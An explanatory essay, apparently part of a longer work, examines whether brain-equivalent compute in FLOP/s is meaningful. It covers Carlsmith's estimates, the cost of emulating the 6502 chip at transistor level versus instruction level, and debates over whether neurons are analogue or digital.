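# Can digital computers be used to estimate the computing power of a brain?

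## What is being compared, and what is the objection?

Brain-equivalent compute is the rate of digital calculation that would match a human brain. Researchers usually state it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the unit engineers use to rate supercomputers and AI chips. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, an AI Impacts web page that collects published estimates, gives a range from 10^12 to 10^28. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists an estimate of 10^43, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave in 2008 for simulating the brain's individual molecules. The highest of these figures is 10^31 times the lowest. Some critics think better data would not resolve the disagreement, because a brain is not the kind of thing that has a FLOP/s rating.

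### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, that sends its own signals. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow through, and the voltage jumps briefly. This all-or-nothing pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its far ends.

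The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At a typical synapse, a thin gap separates the two cells. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the end of the axon and sometimes causes small sacs to release chemicals into the gap. The chemicals bind to receptors on the receiving neuron's dendrite, which opens channels and shifts the local voltage slightly towards or away from the threshold. The average size of that effect is the synaptic weight. Weights change with the activity of the neurons on both sides, and neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how brains learn.

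This account is simplified, and Carlsmith lists several other ways brain cells affect one another: chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue, electrical synapses that pass current directly from cell to cell, the electric fields around active neurons, and signals from glia, the non-neuronal cells about as numerous as neurons. Nobody knows how many of these a working model of the brain would need to include.

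The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of only four male brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that, with so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, found 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no good explanation for the gap. This matters little here, since 61 and 99 differ by a factor of only 1.6. The number of synapses is less certain, with common figures between 10^14 and 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 for each of 86 billion neurons. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* cites an estimate of about 7,000 for a neuron in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The whole brain uses only 10 to 20 watts, according to *Information Thermodynamics*.

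### What a FLOP is, and what a rate of FLOPs leaves out

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some significant digits multiplied by a base raised to an exponent. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image. A machine using it to classify a hundred images every second would need 10^12 FLOP/s. Training the program took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much as classifying one image. Estimates of brain-equivalent compute normally cover running a finished system and exclude training.

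For scale, Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, an Nvidia chip that then cost around $10,000, and 4 × 10^17 for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives about 5 × 10^16 for a single Nvidia accelerator of the 2026 Rubin generation. But the Rubin figure counts operations on four-bit numbers, which take far less circuitry and energy than the operations on 64-bit numbers counted in the standard ranking of supercomputers. So even two computers with the same FLOP/s may be doing quite different amounts of work.

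A rate of operations also omits a computer's other requirements. The machine must have enough memory to hold its data, move that data to the arithmetic units fast enough (the memory bandwidth), and pass results between chips. Any of these can limit what it can run. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than the available memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

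Language models have the same problem. To produce each new word or piece of a word for a single user, the machine must read all the model's stored weights. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting the performance of AI hardware, gives the example of Llama-3 8B, a small model running on one chip. Increasing memory bandwidth by 10 per cent cuts the delay per word by 8.8 per cent, while increasing peak FLOP/s by the same proportion has no effect. A model with 70 billion weights would need 2,800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to produce a word every 50 milliseconds. Nvidia's A100 chip supplies about 2,000, and faster arithmetic would not make up the difference. Models too large for one chip face a further delay, because the chips must exchange frequent small messages and each message takes time to arrive. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference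 Hardware* (2026) therefore recommends work on memory and on the delay between chips rather than on compute.

Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and communication are adequate, and estimates only how much arithmetic is needed. He accepts that, as a result, nobody can tell from such an estimate which actual machine would be sufficient.

### Why anyone wants the figure

The oldest use of these estimates is forecasting. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, both estimated the computing power of a brain and extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match it. The standard objection is that hardware does nothing without the right software. Both men knew this and offered further arguments about software. Moravec held that computing power determined how fast AI advanced.

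Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. The report was meant to be one of several inputs to that question. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was studying how much computation it would take to *train* such systems, which depends partly on how much it takes to run them, because training consists of running a system a great many times.

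More recent work uses the brain as a unit of computing capacity. Sharma estimates how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy supply could support by multiplying the available power by the efficiency of current hardware, then dividing by 10^16 FLOP/s to get a number of "brain-equivalents". If humanity spent all its present energy on computing, the answer would be about 2 billion brains. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects the capacity of future AI chips and converts it into a number of mind-like AI systems, using Carlsmith's benchmark of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. Such counts are meaningful only if the brain figure is, and an error in that figure changes the count by the same factor. Sharma allows that the true value may lie anywhere from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which would put the count anywhere from 20 billion brains down to 200 million.

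### The objection

Doubts about the figure turn up in journals as well as in online comments. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, write that giving nervous systems a speed in FLOP/s is "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement or simply not comparable". A reader's comment under the AI Impacts page is blunter: for a brain, "FLOPS is a meaningless measurement." Carlsmith mentions a whole family of such complaints, among them that the brain has no standard clock, that it is analogue, random and chaotic, and that its memory works differently. Put as an argument, the objection runs:

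1. FLOP/s measures digital operations.
2. The brain performs no digital operations, since its signals are graded, noisy and continuous in time.
3. The brain has no fixed memory locations whose contents one could count.
4. Therefore no FLOP/s figure can describe a brain.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. A digital system represents information by a finite set of distinct states, and restores those states when noise disturbs them. A FLOP takes two numbers represented this way and returns a third. The reader also comments that even in an ordinary processor, FLOP/s measures the speed of only the unit that does floating-point arithmetic. A processor also fetches instructions from memory, decodes them and sends them to the right circuits, in time with a clock, whereas the brain has no such stages.

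Premise 2 is a claim about physics. An analogue system represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that varies with it, usually continuously, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) set out the case that brains are like this, which others have also made in the debate over machine consciousness. Neurons can spike at any moment, not only at the tick of a clock; voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly across space; and a membrane voltage can take any value within its range. Some add an argument from chaos. In a chaotic system very small differences grow into large ones, so a computer that rounds its numbers will eventually diverge from the continuous system it is imitating. Biologists also use the label "analogue"; Delvigne, Fedorec and Garza, in their contribution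 to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), argue that living systems "form a distinct class of analog computers".

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that trains of spikes are graded rather than digital, even though an all-or-nothing spike resembles the 1 in a string of 1s and 0s. Digital encoding requires a finite number of types of digit, each with a definite position in a string. A neuron also adds together the effects of thousands of inputs that arrive over continuous time, so even if each input is fairly discrete when it arrives, the sum is not.

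Premise 3 moves from processing to storage. A computer's memory consists of numbered locations that each hold a fixed number of bits, and its capacity is the number of locations multiplied by the bits in each. Nothing in the brain obviously corresponds to a numbered location. A brain seems to store what it has learned largely in its synaptic weights, in the same junctions that carry its signals, and synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear throughout life. According to the same 2025 paper, components of nervous systems blend into one another, whereas parts that carry separate digits would need sharp boundaries. Storage matters to an argument about FLOP/s, which is a speed, because anyone who wants to estimate the computation needed for a digital model of the brain has to say what the model keeps in memory and how often it updates each item. They can't make that estimate if there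 are no items to list.

Even if all three premises are granted, (4) does not follow without a further assumption, which critics seldom state. They must assume that a unit can describe a system only if the system performs the operations the unit counts, or if somebody could convert its activity into those operations without arbitrary choices. The obvious conversion is to ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to emulate the brain, that is, to run a model of its internal parts. The reader's comment challenges this step with an example. A computer needs a very high FLOP/s rate for real-time emulation of three large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand small ones, while a cheap chip from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate the Zilog Z80, a simple early microprocessor. Judged by the FLOP/s needed to emulate them, the molecules are the more powerful computer, though they compute nothing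 of interest. A high FLOP/s requirement for emulating the brain might likewise reflect its chemistry and not its thinking.

### Two conclusions of different strength

The phrase "no figure can describe a brain" covers two positions. The stronger is that no estimate is meaningful. Estimating the brain's computing power at 10^15 FLOP/s would then be like estimating the weight of a melody. The figure would be neither too high nor too low, and further neuroscience could not improve it. The reader's comment expresses this view, and Stiefel and Coggan describe it as the worst case.

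Most people who publish figures already accept the weak conclusion, that estimates are meaningful but very uncertain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 per cent, but he asks readers to treat all his numbers as tentative. Sharma writes that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", and uses 10^16 as a rough yardstick. Shiller grants that brains do no floating-point arithmetic and that any comparison therefore needs a translation. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a figure of at least 10^17 operations per second for the brain's synapses, and warns in the same sentence that the analogy with digital computers is not literal.

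The weak and strong conclusions start from the same facts about noise, graded signals and missing knowledge, so it is easy to move from one to the other, but different evidence would count against each. Better measurements of how often neurons fire, or of which chemical processes matter to behaviour, would narrow the uncertainty that the weak conclusion describes. Even a perfect map of every synapse would not refute the strong conclusion, which is that there is no quantity to measure. The spread of published figures does not settle which conclusion is right. A range of 31 orders of magnitude could be expected if the question had no answer, but also if researchers had been answering several different questions under one name.

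## What could "equivalent to a brain" mean?

People who give a FLOP/s figure for the brain seldom explain in what respect a computer must match it. When Carlsmith began his project, he expected to find an agreed meaning of equivalence that he hadn't come across. By the end he thought there probably wasn't one, and that people slip easily between related meanings.

He explains the difficulty with a bridge. Suppose a town wants to build a bridge from bricks and wonders whether it has enough, but the only example anyone can study is an old bridge. If it is brick, somebody can count the bricks. If it is steel, an engineer can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, the town might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough. It would not learn the minimum, since one example doesn't reveal the limits of bridge-building and a cleverer design might need far fewer. Nor would it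 learn how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. Bricks can certainly make bridges, but that question has no answer until somebody specifies whether it is about strength, weight, price or something else.

### Sufficient, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith estimates the first of these quantities, the number that is enough. F FLOP/s is enough if, for every cognitive task a human brain can do, some program running at F FLOP/s could do it as well and in the same time. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is reviewing, within a week, a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer would. The definition leaves out consciousness, moral status and personal identity, so anyone who uses such an estimate to count digital minds also needs an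 argument about what makes a system a mind.

If F is sufficient, so is every larger number, because a program can leave the extra capacity idle. F_min is the smallest sufficient number. "10^15 FLOP/s is enough" and "10^21 FLOP/s is enough" can therefore both be true, and they conflict only if the larger figure is also said to be necessary. For this reason, part of the enormous range of published estimates does not reflect disagreement. An estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating individual molecules is compatible with an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for doing the brain's tasks, unless those tasks turn out to depend on molecular detail.

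It is also much easier to show that a budget is enough than that it is necessary. The first takes one working program, while the second requires ruling out every possible program that could run on a smaller budget, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith's claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough implies that F_min is more likely than not at or below 10^15, but he does not try to find F_min itself. Its value depends partly on how much memory the machine may use. A machine with unlimited memory could look up its answers in a huge table and do almost no arithmetic, so he excludes memory in "unrealistically extreme abundance".

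### Four possible meanings

Carlsmith sorts the things people might mean by "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups:

1. the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks, by any method at all;
2. the FLOP/s needed to do them in a way that resembles the brain's;
3. the FLOP/s needed by a system that training, engineering or some other search could actually find;
4. a figure based on some other analogy with built computers, such as the number of operations the brain performs each second.

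He asks whether each concept gives a single number, and whether it does so without an arbitrary choice. He also applies a test that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested to him. When applied to a computer, each concept should give the computer's known speed, which is about 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's V100 chip.

**Any method.** This is F_min, and there is little evidence for estimating it. A brain does the tasks, and existing AI systems do some of them, but neither shows how efficient the best possible program would be. Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, estimates based on the brain would be close to F_min, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. F_min is also of limited use to forecasters, because hardware that is adequate in principle may exist long before anyone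 writes a suitable program.

**Brain-like methods.** Requiring a program to resemble the brain excludes exotic programs, which makes neuroscience more relevant, but the degree of resemblance must be specified. A program could copy the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres and do everything within each by the most efficient method possible. It would be brain-like in one respect, but the computing power it needed would depend on the same unknown limits of efficiency as F_min. Requiring a copy of every molecule is presumably too strict. One can simply stipulate a level between these extremes, such as a unit for each neuron and each synapse but none for each ion channel. Carlsmith's own best guess, a median of around 10^15 FLOP/s, is for a model with units for neurons and synapses, and he concedes that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

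Requiring a computer to run "the brain's algorithm" would be less arbitrary. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. One could then ask how many FLOP/s the algorithm needs, regardless of which parts carry it out. But a real machine can have several algorithmic levels at once. Carlsmith gives the example of somebody playing the video game Donkey Kong on a 6502, an early microprocessor. It is unclear whether another machine playing it "the way the 6502 does" must copy the individual transistors, the logic gates they form, or only the arithmetic unit those gates form.

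Choosing the lowest level fails Christiano's test. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can deliver. Nick Beckstead, who guided Carlsmith's project, suggested instead requiring every state of the program to correspond to a state of the brain, and every step of the program to correspond to a change between brain states. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but worries that the result would depend on which operations are treated as basic and therefore exempt from the rule.

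**Findable systems.** A forecaster might prefer to use the FLOP/s of the first system people build that does the brain's tasks. Carlsmith likes this best of the findability concepts because it bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. But that number depends on research methods, data and money, and the brain provides little evidence about those. Other versions use the system that a search resembling evolution would find, or the one that an engineer "as good as evolution" would build, but these are hard to define.

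**Other analogies.** Counting the brain's "operations per second" requires deciding what counts as an operation. It could be an ion channel opening or closing, or a spike crossing a synapse, and the first happens far more often than the second. Counting the brain's FLOP/s has the same problem. A neuron may do something like addition when it sums its inputs, but other processes don't correspond to one arithmetic step. Somebody has to decide how closely to model them, which again means choosing a brain-like level.

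If a brain's computing power means how much arithmetic a person can do, it is absurdly low. An average person with pen and paper takes about 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes, to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The usual school method requires a hundred single-digit products and then a long addition, so five seconds per product is not especially slow. If the whole multiplication counts as one FLOP, the person achieves 0.002 FLOP/s, and a single V100 matches 5 × 10^16 people, about six million times the world's population.

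The figure is a fair measure for long multiplication. But the same person can recognise a photograph in under a second, and the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to process one image. By that comparison, the person's brain is equivalent to at least 10^10 FLOP/s, five trillion times the figure for multiplication. A better program might shrink the gap, but an estimate of the computing power needed for all the brain's tasks must cover the most demanding of them, and long multiplication is a poor guide to how much that task needs.

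Carlsmith finds one analogy with computers more promising. It measures the brain by the FLOP/s needed for the hardest useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could program it to do. No programmer could get more than 10^14 FLOP/s out of a V100, so the idea passes Christiano's test. But it is unclear what counts as programming a brain. If it means teaching, the brain's own ways of learning limit the result, and people who learn long multiplication remain very slow at it. If it includes altering neurons directly, the definition has to specify how much alteration would make the brain a different device.

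### The cost of emulating a 6502

With the 6502 microprocessor, we can measure the effect of choosing the wrong level. The chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and ran at roughly a million clock cycles a second (1 MHz). Enthusiasts in the Visual6502 project dissolved the casing of some of these chips, photographed the silicon and traced the connections. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that the project found 3,510 transistors in the images and inferred another 1,018 from the layout of the circuit.

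With this map, a program can emulate the chip by treating each transistor as a switch. When the clock changes, some switches flip, which changes the state of the wires, which flips more switches. The program recalculates until nothing changes. Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, found that this takes 10 to 18 passes for each half-cycle of the clock. According to the Visual6502 wiki, the first public version, which displayed an animation in a web browser, ran at about one cycle a second, and a version written in C ran at about 1,000. Wojtowicz sped up a Java version from about 900 cycles a second to between 3,200 and 3,500. Steil's *perfect6502* ran at a thirtieth of the original chip's speed on a high-end processor of 2020.

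An instruction-level emulator reproduces the effect of each instruction without simulating the transistors. It keeps a record of what is in the chip's memory and registers (its few internal storage slots), reads each instruction in the game or other software, and updates the record accordingly. ClassicHasClass's *6o6* describes a 6502 emulator that itself runs on a 6502. It executes about 50 instructions for each one it emulates, and runs 30 to 50 times slower than the chip running the same software directly.

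The table divides the clock speed of the host, the machine running the emulator, by the number of 6502 cycles emulated per second. It assumes a 1 GHz host for the C version, as Carlsmith does, and a 4 GHz host for *perfect6502*.

| Source | What the program emulates | 6502 cycles per second | Host cycles per 6502 cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual6502 wiki | transistors | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
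| Wojtowicz | transistors | 3,200–3,500 | 740,000–810,000 |
| Steil | transistors | about 33,000 | about 120,000 |
| ClassicHasClass | instructions | 20,000–33,000 | 30–50 |

Emulating transistors therefore takes between about 2,400 and 33,000 times as much computation as emulating instructions. The real gap is probably larger, because one cycle of a modern processor does more work than one cycle of a 6502. An instruction-level emulator on a chip from the 1970s runs about as fast as a transistor-level emulator on one of the fastest processors of 2020. Most of the difference comes from the level at which the program describes the chip. Noise and continuous signals can't explain it, since the emulated chip and its hosts are all digital.

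These measured times depend on the kind of machine running the simulation. The Visual6502 wiki describes a version of the transistor map, partly simplified into logic gates, that runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. It emulates the 6502 at full speed with a clock of about 50 MHz, or 50 FPGA cycles per 6502 cycle. It needs so few cycles because the circuits update many parts of the model at once, so the total amount of work may still be large.

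The emulator that needs less computing power also doesn't reproduce everything the original chip does. Wojtowicz notes that software that relied on undocumented features or exact timing often needs special handling. Even the FPGA version failed a test of 16 unsupported instructions, which cause behaviour on the real chip that the wiki describes as essentially analogue. Thirty to fifty host cycles are enough to reproduce the chip's official functions, but whether they are enough to reproduce what the chip does depends on whether its quirks count. An estimate for the brain requires a similar decision about which of the brain's behaviours matter.

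### Finding the cheap description

An engineer can write an instruction-level emulator of the 6502 because the chip came with a manual, but nobody has a manual for the brain. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover what the 6502's manual contains. They applied these methods to the simulated chip as it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were a behaviour of an animal.

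In one experiment, researchers imitated the study of brain damage by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. The fault stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors and only one game for 186. Transistors in the second group belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". In another experiment, some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though none of them had any direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings. A statistical search for patterns across all the transistors found the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Even together, the analyses did not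 produce the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers through an arithmetic unit.

The test was harsh in some ways. The games ran only through startup, and none of them isolated a single kind of calculation, which the researchers think would have made the results more meaningful. Still, the researchers had complete recordings and a perfect wiring diagram, which was enough to simulate the chip. No one has nearly as much data for a brain. Someone with only the diagram and these analyses would have had to count the chip's computation transistor by transistor, and would have overestimated the computation needed for its intended job by a factor of thousands. Estimates that count neurons and synapses may be too high for the same reason.

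Human designers gave the 6502 a layer of instructions that programmers could use without thinking about transistors, but evolution had no obvious reason to separate levels so neatly in the brain. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. Carlsmith points out that an estimate of computing power can also be too low, which happens if the model omits something the tasks depend on. That risk was small for the 6502 because engineers know how a transistor responds to its inputs, but neuroscientists have no equally complete account of a neuron.

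### What is left of the objection

Carlsmith's estimates require only that a computer performing some number of FLOP/s can do the brain's tasks. He states explicitly that the brain need not do anything resembling a FLOP. Estimates of a sufficient number of FLOP/s therefore don't need the assumption behind the objection to FLOP/s figures, that a unit can describe only a system that performs the operations it counts, or something convertible into them.

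The 6502, for example, has no floating-point circuits, so its own FLOP/s rating is arguably zero. Each of its instructions takes at least two clock cycles, so at 1 MHz it executes at most 500,000 a second. If a host computer needs 50 instructions to emulate each one, 25 million simple operations a second are enough to do the chip's official job. That figure is meaningful whatever the chip's own operations are like, and would be even if the chip were analogue, provided a digital program could still do the job.

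The objection that the brain has no numbered memory locations is also somewhat weaker, because the program can store information differently from the brain. The objection still matters for estimates based on the brain's parts.

Critics are right to object to the word "equivalent", because the computing power needed to emulate something doesn't measure how much useful computing it does. The reader who compared a few molecules with a Z80 processor made this point, and the 6502 figures support it. Carlsmith accepts that no single number is the brain's FLOP/s equivalent. A forecaster who says machines will match brains when they reach 10^15 FLOP/s is claiming more than the estimate supports.

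A budget can be sufficient only if some digital program can do the brain's tasks at all. Carlsmith assumes that such a program is possible on ordinary, non-quantum computers. He notes that scientists widely share this assumption, but he does not defend it. Its critics include the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematical reasoning is not a computation. A critic who relies on the brain's analogue signals must make a similarly strong claim, that those signals let the brain do something no digital program could do at any speed. AI systems already do many of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, or similar ones, so the critic would have to find an example among the remaining tasks.

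## Is the brain digital, analogue or neither?

The objection's second premise is that the brain performs no digital operations, because its signals are graded, noisy and continuous in time. This is roughly right, but people use "analogue" in two senses, and a neuron can be analogue in one and not the other.

### Two meanings of "analogue"

One contrast is between discrete quantities, which change in jumps, and continuous ones, which can take any value within their range. The other is between two ways of representing something. A digital computer represents six as 110, a string of symbols whose meaning depends on their positions. Seven is 111 and eight is 1000, and no physical quantity in the machine has to grow as the number does. An old-fashioned analogue computer might represent six as six volts and seven as seven volts, and add two numbers by adding their voltages.

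The philosopher Corey Maley thinks only the second contrast defines analogue computing. In *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), he rejects the usual view that analogue computing has to be continuous, and points to historical analogue computers that were not. An article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes a component with rotating hands, like a clock's, that closed a circuit at some points and opened it at others. Each point was connected to a different voltage, so the output jumped from value to value. The component was still analogue because it represented six as six volts. A more familiar example is a clock with a ticking second hand, which moves in jumps but whose angle still grows with the time that has passed.

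A digital device can use physical quantities that vary smoothly. The voltage in a computer chip passes through every intermediate value as a transistor switches, but the chip treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and pushes stray values back towards the nearer of the two. So finding jumps or smooth changes in a neuron isn't enough to classify it as digital or analogue. That also requires knowing what the neuron's physical states represent, and whether anything restores the signal after noise disturbs it.

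### Through a neuron, step by step

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, a variable amount of calcium flows in. Each small sac of transmitter then either empties into the gap between neurons or doesn't. This is partly random, so two identical spikes can have different effects. On the other side of the gap, each receptor channel is either open or closed, but so many act together that the total current varies almost smoothly.

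The voltage in the dendrites is graded. Small shifts from many synapses spread, fade and add together, and the sum depends on where the synapses are and how close together in time their signals arrive. But some events in the dendrites are all-or-nothing. In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, a talk about his work with Jaan Aru, the neuroscientist Borjan Milinkovic describes local spikes that begin in a dendrite and can travel towards the cell body or away from it. These spikes help the dendrite detect the order in which its inputs arrived.

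At the threshold, the neuron converts this graded voltage into a yes-or-no event. A stimulus that barely reaches the threshold produces almost the same spike as one that easily exceeds it, and the axon regenerates the spike along the way so that it doesn't fade. This signal restoration makes the presence or absence of a spike fully digital. The spike's timing isn't digital, because nothing in the axon corrects the delay if noise makes a spike leave a millisecond late. If the brain uses the rate or timing of spikes to carry information, the axon protects only part of the signal from noise.

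Other influences on the neuron are entirely graded. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread through the tissue and change how readily neurons respond, vary in concentration, and the electric fields around active neurons vary in strength. Some neurons, including the light-sensitive cells of the eye, normally don't spike and pass on a graded voltage instead. Milinkovic cites work from the 1990s showing that these graded signals can carry more information per second than trains of spikes.

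Neurons depend on all-or-nothing events at several stages, so the claim of "no digital operations" is too strong. But graded quantities largely determine when the next such event happens.

### Von Neumann's mixed system

John von Neumann, the mathematician whose 1945 design most computers still follow, reached a similar view in lectures published after his death as *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). He begins by calling the nervous system "prima facie digital". A spike can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. A neuron that fires only when two spikes arrive together performs the logical operation "and", while one that needs only a single spike performs "or".

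He then takes much of this back. A real neuron may have hundreds of synapses, and its response may depend on which of them are active as well as how many. Spikes count as simultaneous if they arrive within a short period without sharp limits. By his figures, a neuron needs about 15 milliseconds to recover fully from a spike, but it can fire again after about 5 if the stimulus is unusually strong. Some fibres in the optic nerve respond only to changes in brightness.

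Von Neumann allows that these complications may serve no purpose. If they do serve one, a neuron is more than one basic component, and anyone counting the brain's components should presumably count synapses instead. He thought this might raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100. With today's synapse counts, the factor would be 1,000 or more. The choice between counting neurons and counting synapses, which he identified in the 1950s, is one of the main reasons why later estimates of brain-equivalent compute differ.

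He himself concluded that the system is mixed, with signals that change from digital to analogue and back. Spikes make a muscle contract or a gland release a chemical, both of which vary by degree. Receptors inside the body detect the change and send new spikes. He saw the same alternation in genes, which are digital but act by controlling the production of enzymes.

Von Neumann argued that even the spikes do not form a digital code when they carry quantities. In the nerves that report pressure, for instance, a stronger stimulus produces more spikes per second, usually between 50 and 200. He called this code statistical because the frequency of the spikes carries the message. It tolerates errors well, since losing one spike in a hundred changes the message by only 1 per cent. A digital computer stores 100 as 1100100, and losing the first 1 would change it to 36.

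The code gains this reliability by giving up precision. Von Neumann estimated that it could convey two or three decimal digits, whereas he would have expected a computer doing tasks as complicated as the brain's to need ten or twelve. A single fibre is even less precise over short periods. At 200 spikes a second, it sends only 20 in a tenth of a second, so counting them distinguishes about 20 levels. But the brain can combine signals from many fibres, and von Neumann suggested that statistical relations between their spike trains might also carry information.

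Von Neumann also inferred from the low precision that the nervous system must have little "arithmetical depth", meaning that it does few calculations one after another and many side by side. In a long calculation, errors carry over from each step to the next and may grow. If every step makes the result 1 per cent too large, the result is 3 per cent too large after three steps, but 2.7 times what it should be after a hundred. A machine accurate to ten digits could take the same hundred steps with negligible error. Von Neumann's example of little depth was the retina, which reorganises the image from the eye in only three successive synapses.

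The inference holds only for chains of steps with no error correction between them, and von Neumann's 1956 work on unreliable components covered ways to correct such errors. People can also carry out long calculations, though slowly. In his closing section, *The Language of the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics*, von Neumann suggests that the mathematics people consciously use may be a secondary language built on the brain's own, much as an emulated machine runs on its host. That would help explain why people are so slow at long multiplication.

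### A kind of its own, or a question of definition?

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher, and Sonya Bahar, a biophysicist, put neural computation in a class of its own rather than calling it "mixed". In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), they define analogue computation by its continuous signals and digital computation by its strings of digits. Typical spike trains aren't continuous, because they consist of separate spikes, and they aren't strings of digits, because their rate or exact timing matters. Piccinini and Bahar therefore call for mathematical theories designed for neural computation. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), a post on The Brains Blog, Piccinini allows that some neural signals may still turn out to be digital, or nearly so.

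By Maley's definition, however, a neuron's firing rate is an analogue representation of pressure if it rises with the pressure on the skin, even though it consists of separate spikes. Maley (2018) therefore suggests that brains may be computers "of the analog kind". Piccinini says he agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given that definition, so their disagreement about firing rates is mostly over how to define "analogue". Precise spike timing is harder to fit to Maley's definition, because it is less obvious which magnitude would vary with the thing represented.

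An engineer might also object that anyone can turn a spike train into a string of digits. The engineer could divide time into one-millisecond slots and write 1 for each slot with a spike and 0 for each without, so that a second of one neuron's output becomes 1,000 binary digits. Piccinini and Bahar could reply that the engineer invented the slots and the neuron receiving the spikes doesn't use them. That seems right, but the engineer still has a digital record of when each spike occurred, to within a millisecond.

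Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI, argued in 2022 that much of the wider dispute over whether brains are computers is about the word "computer". Most people take it to mean something like a laptop, which, unlike a brain, stores data in one place, processes it in another and mostly follows instructions in sequence. According to Richards and Lillicrap, computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, meaning any function that a step-by-step procedure can work out. By that definition a brain is literally a computer, since a person with enough time and paper could follow any program.

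In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that this definition is too broad. A large pile of electronic components could also compute any computable function if somebody wired it suitably, but the pile is not a computer. For Brette, a computer is something a user can program, and nobody programs a brain. Evolution selects among random changes without a goal. Learning follows biological rules and can't install just any program, which is why a cat cannot program itself to play chess. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, he adds that models of neural networks look programmable only because the modeller treats synaptic weights as settings, whereas in a brain the weights change as part of the process under study.

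The best reply to Brette is still that a person with pencil and paper can calculate by following instructions. In 2022 he conceded that an educated person doing this might be a computer in a literal, though trivial, sense. His later book denies that even a person can be one. The earlier position is more convincing, because a person given different instructions carries out a different calculation. But following instructions like this is a small part of what brains do, and Brette is right that it doesn't show that seeing or walking consists of similar steps.

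His definition is also stricter than measurement requires. A simple pocket calculator has fixed circuits and no program its owner can change, but one can still work out how many operations a general-purpose machine would need to do the same sums. If the brain is not programmable, that alone doesn't prevent a similar estimate.

### Can the algorithm be separated from the tissue?

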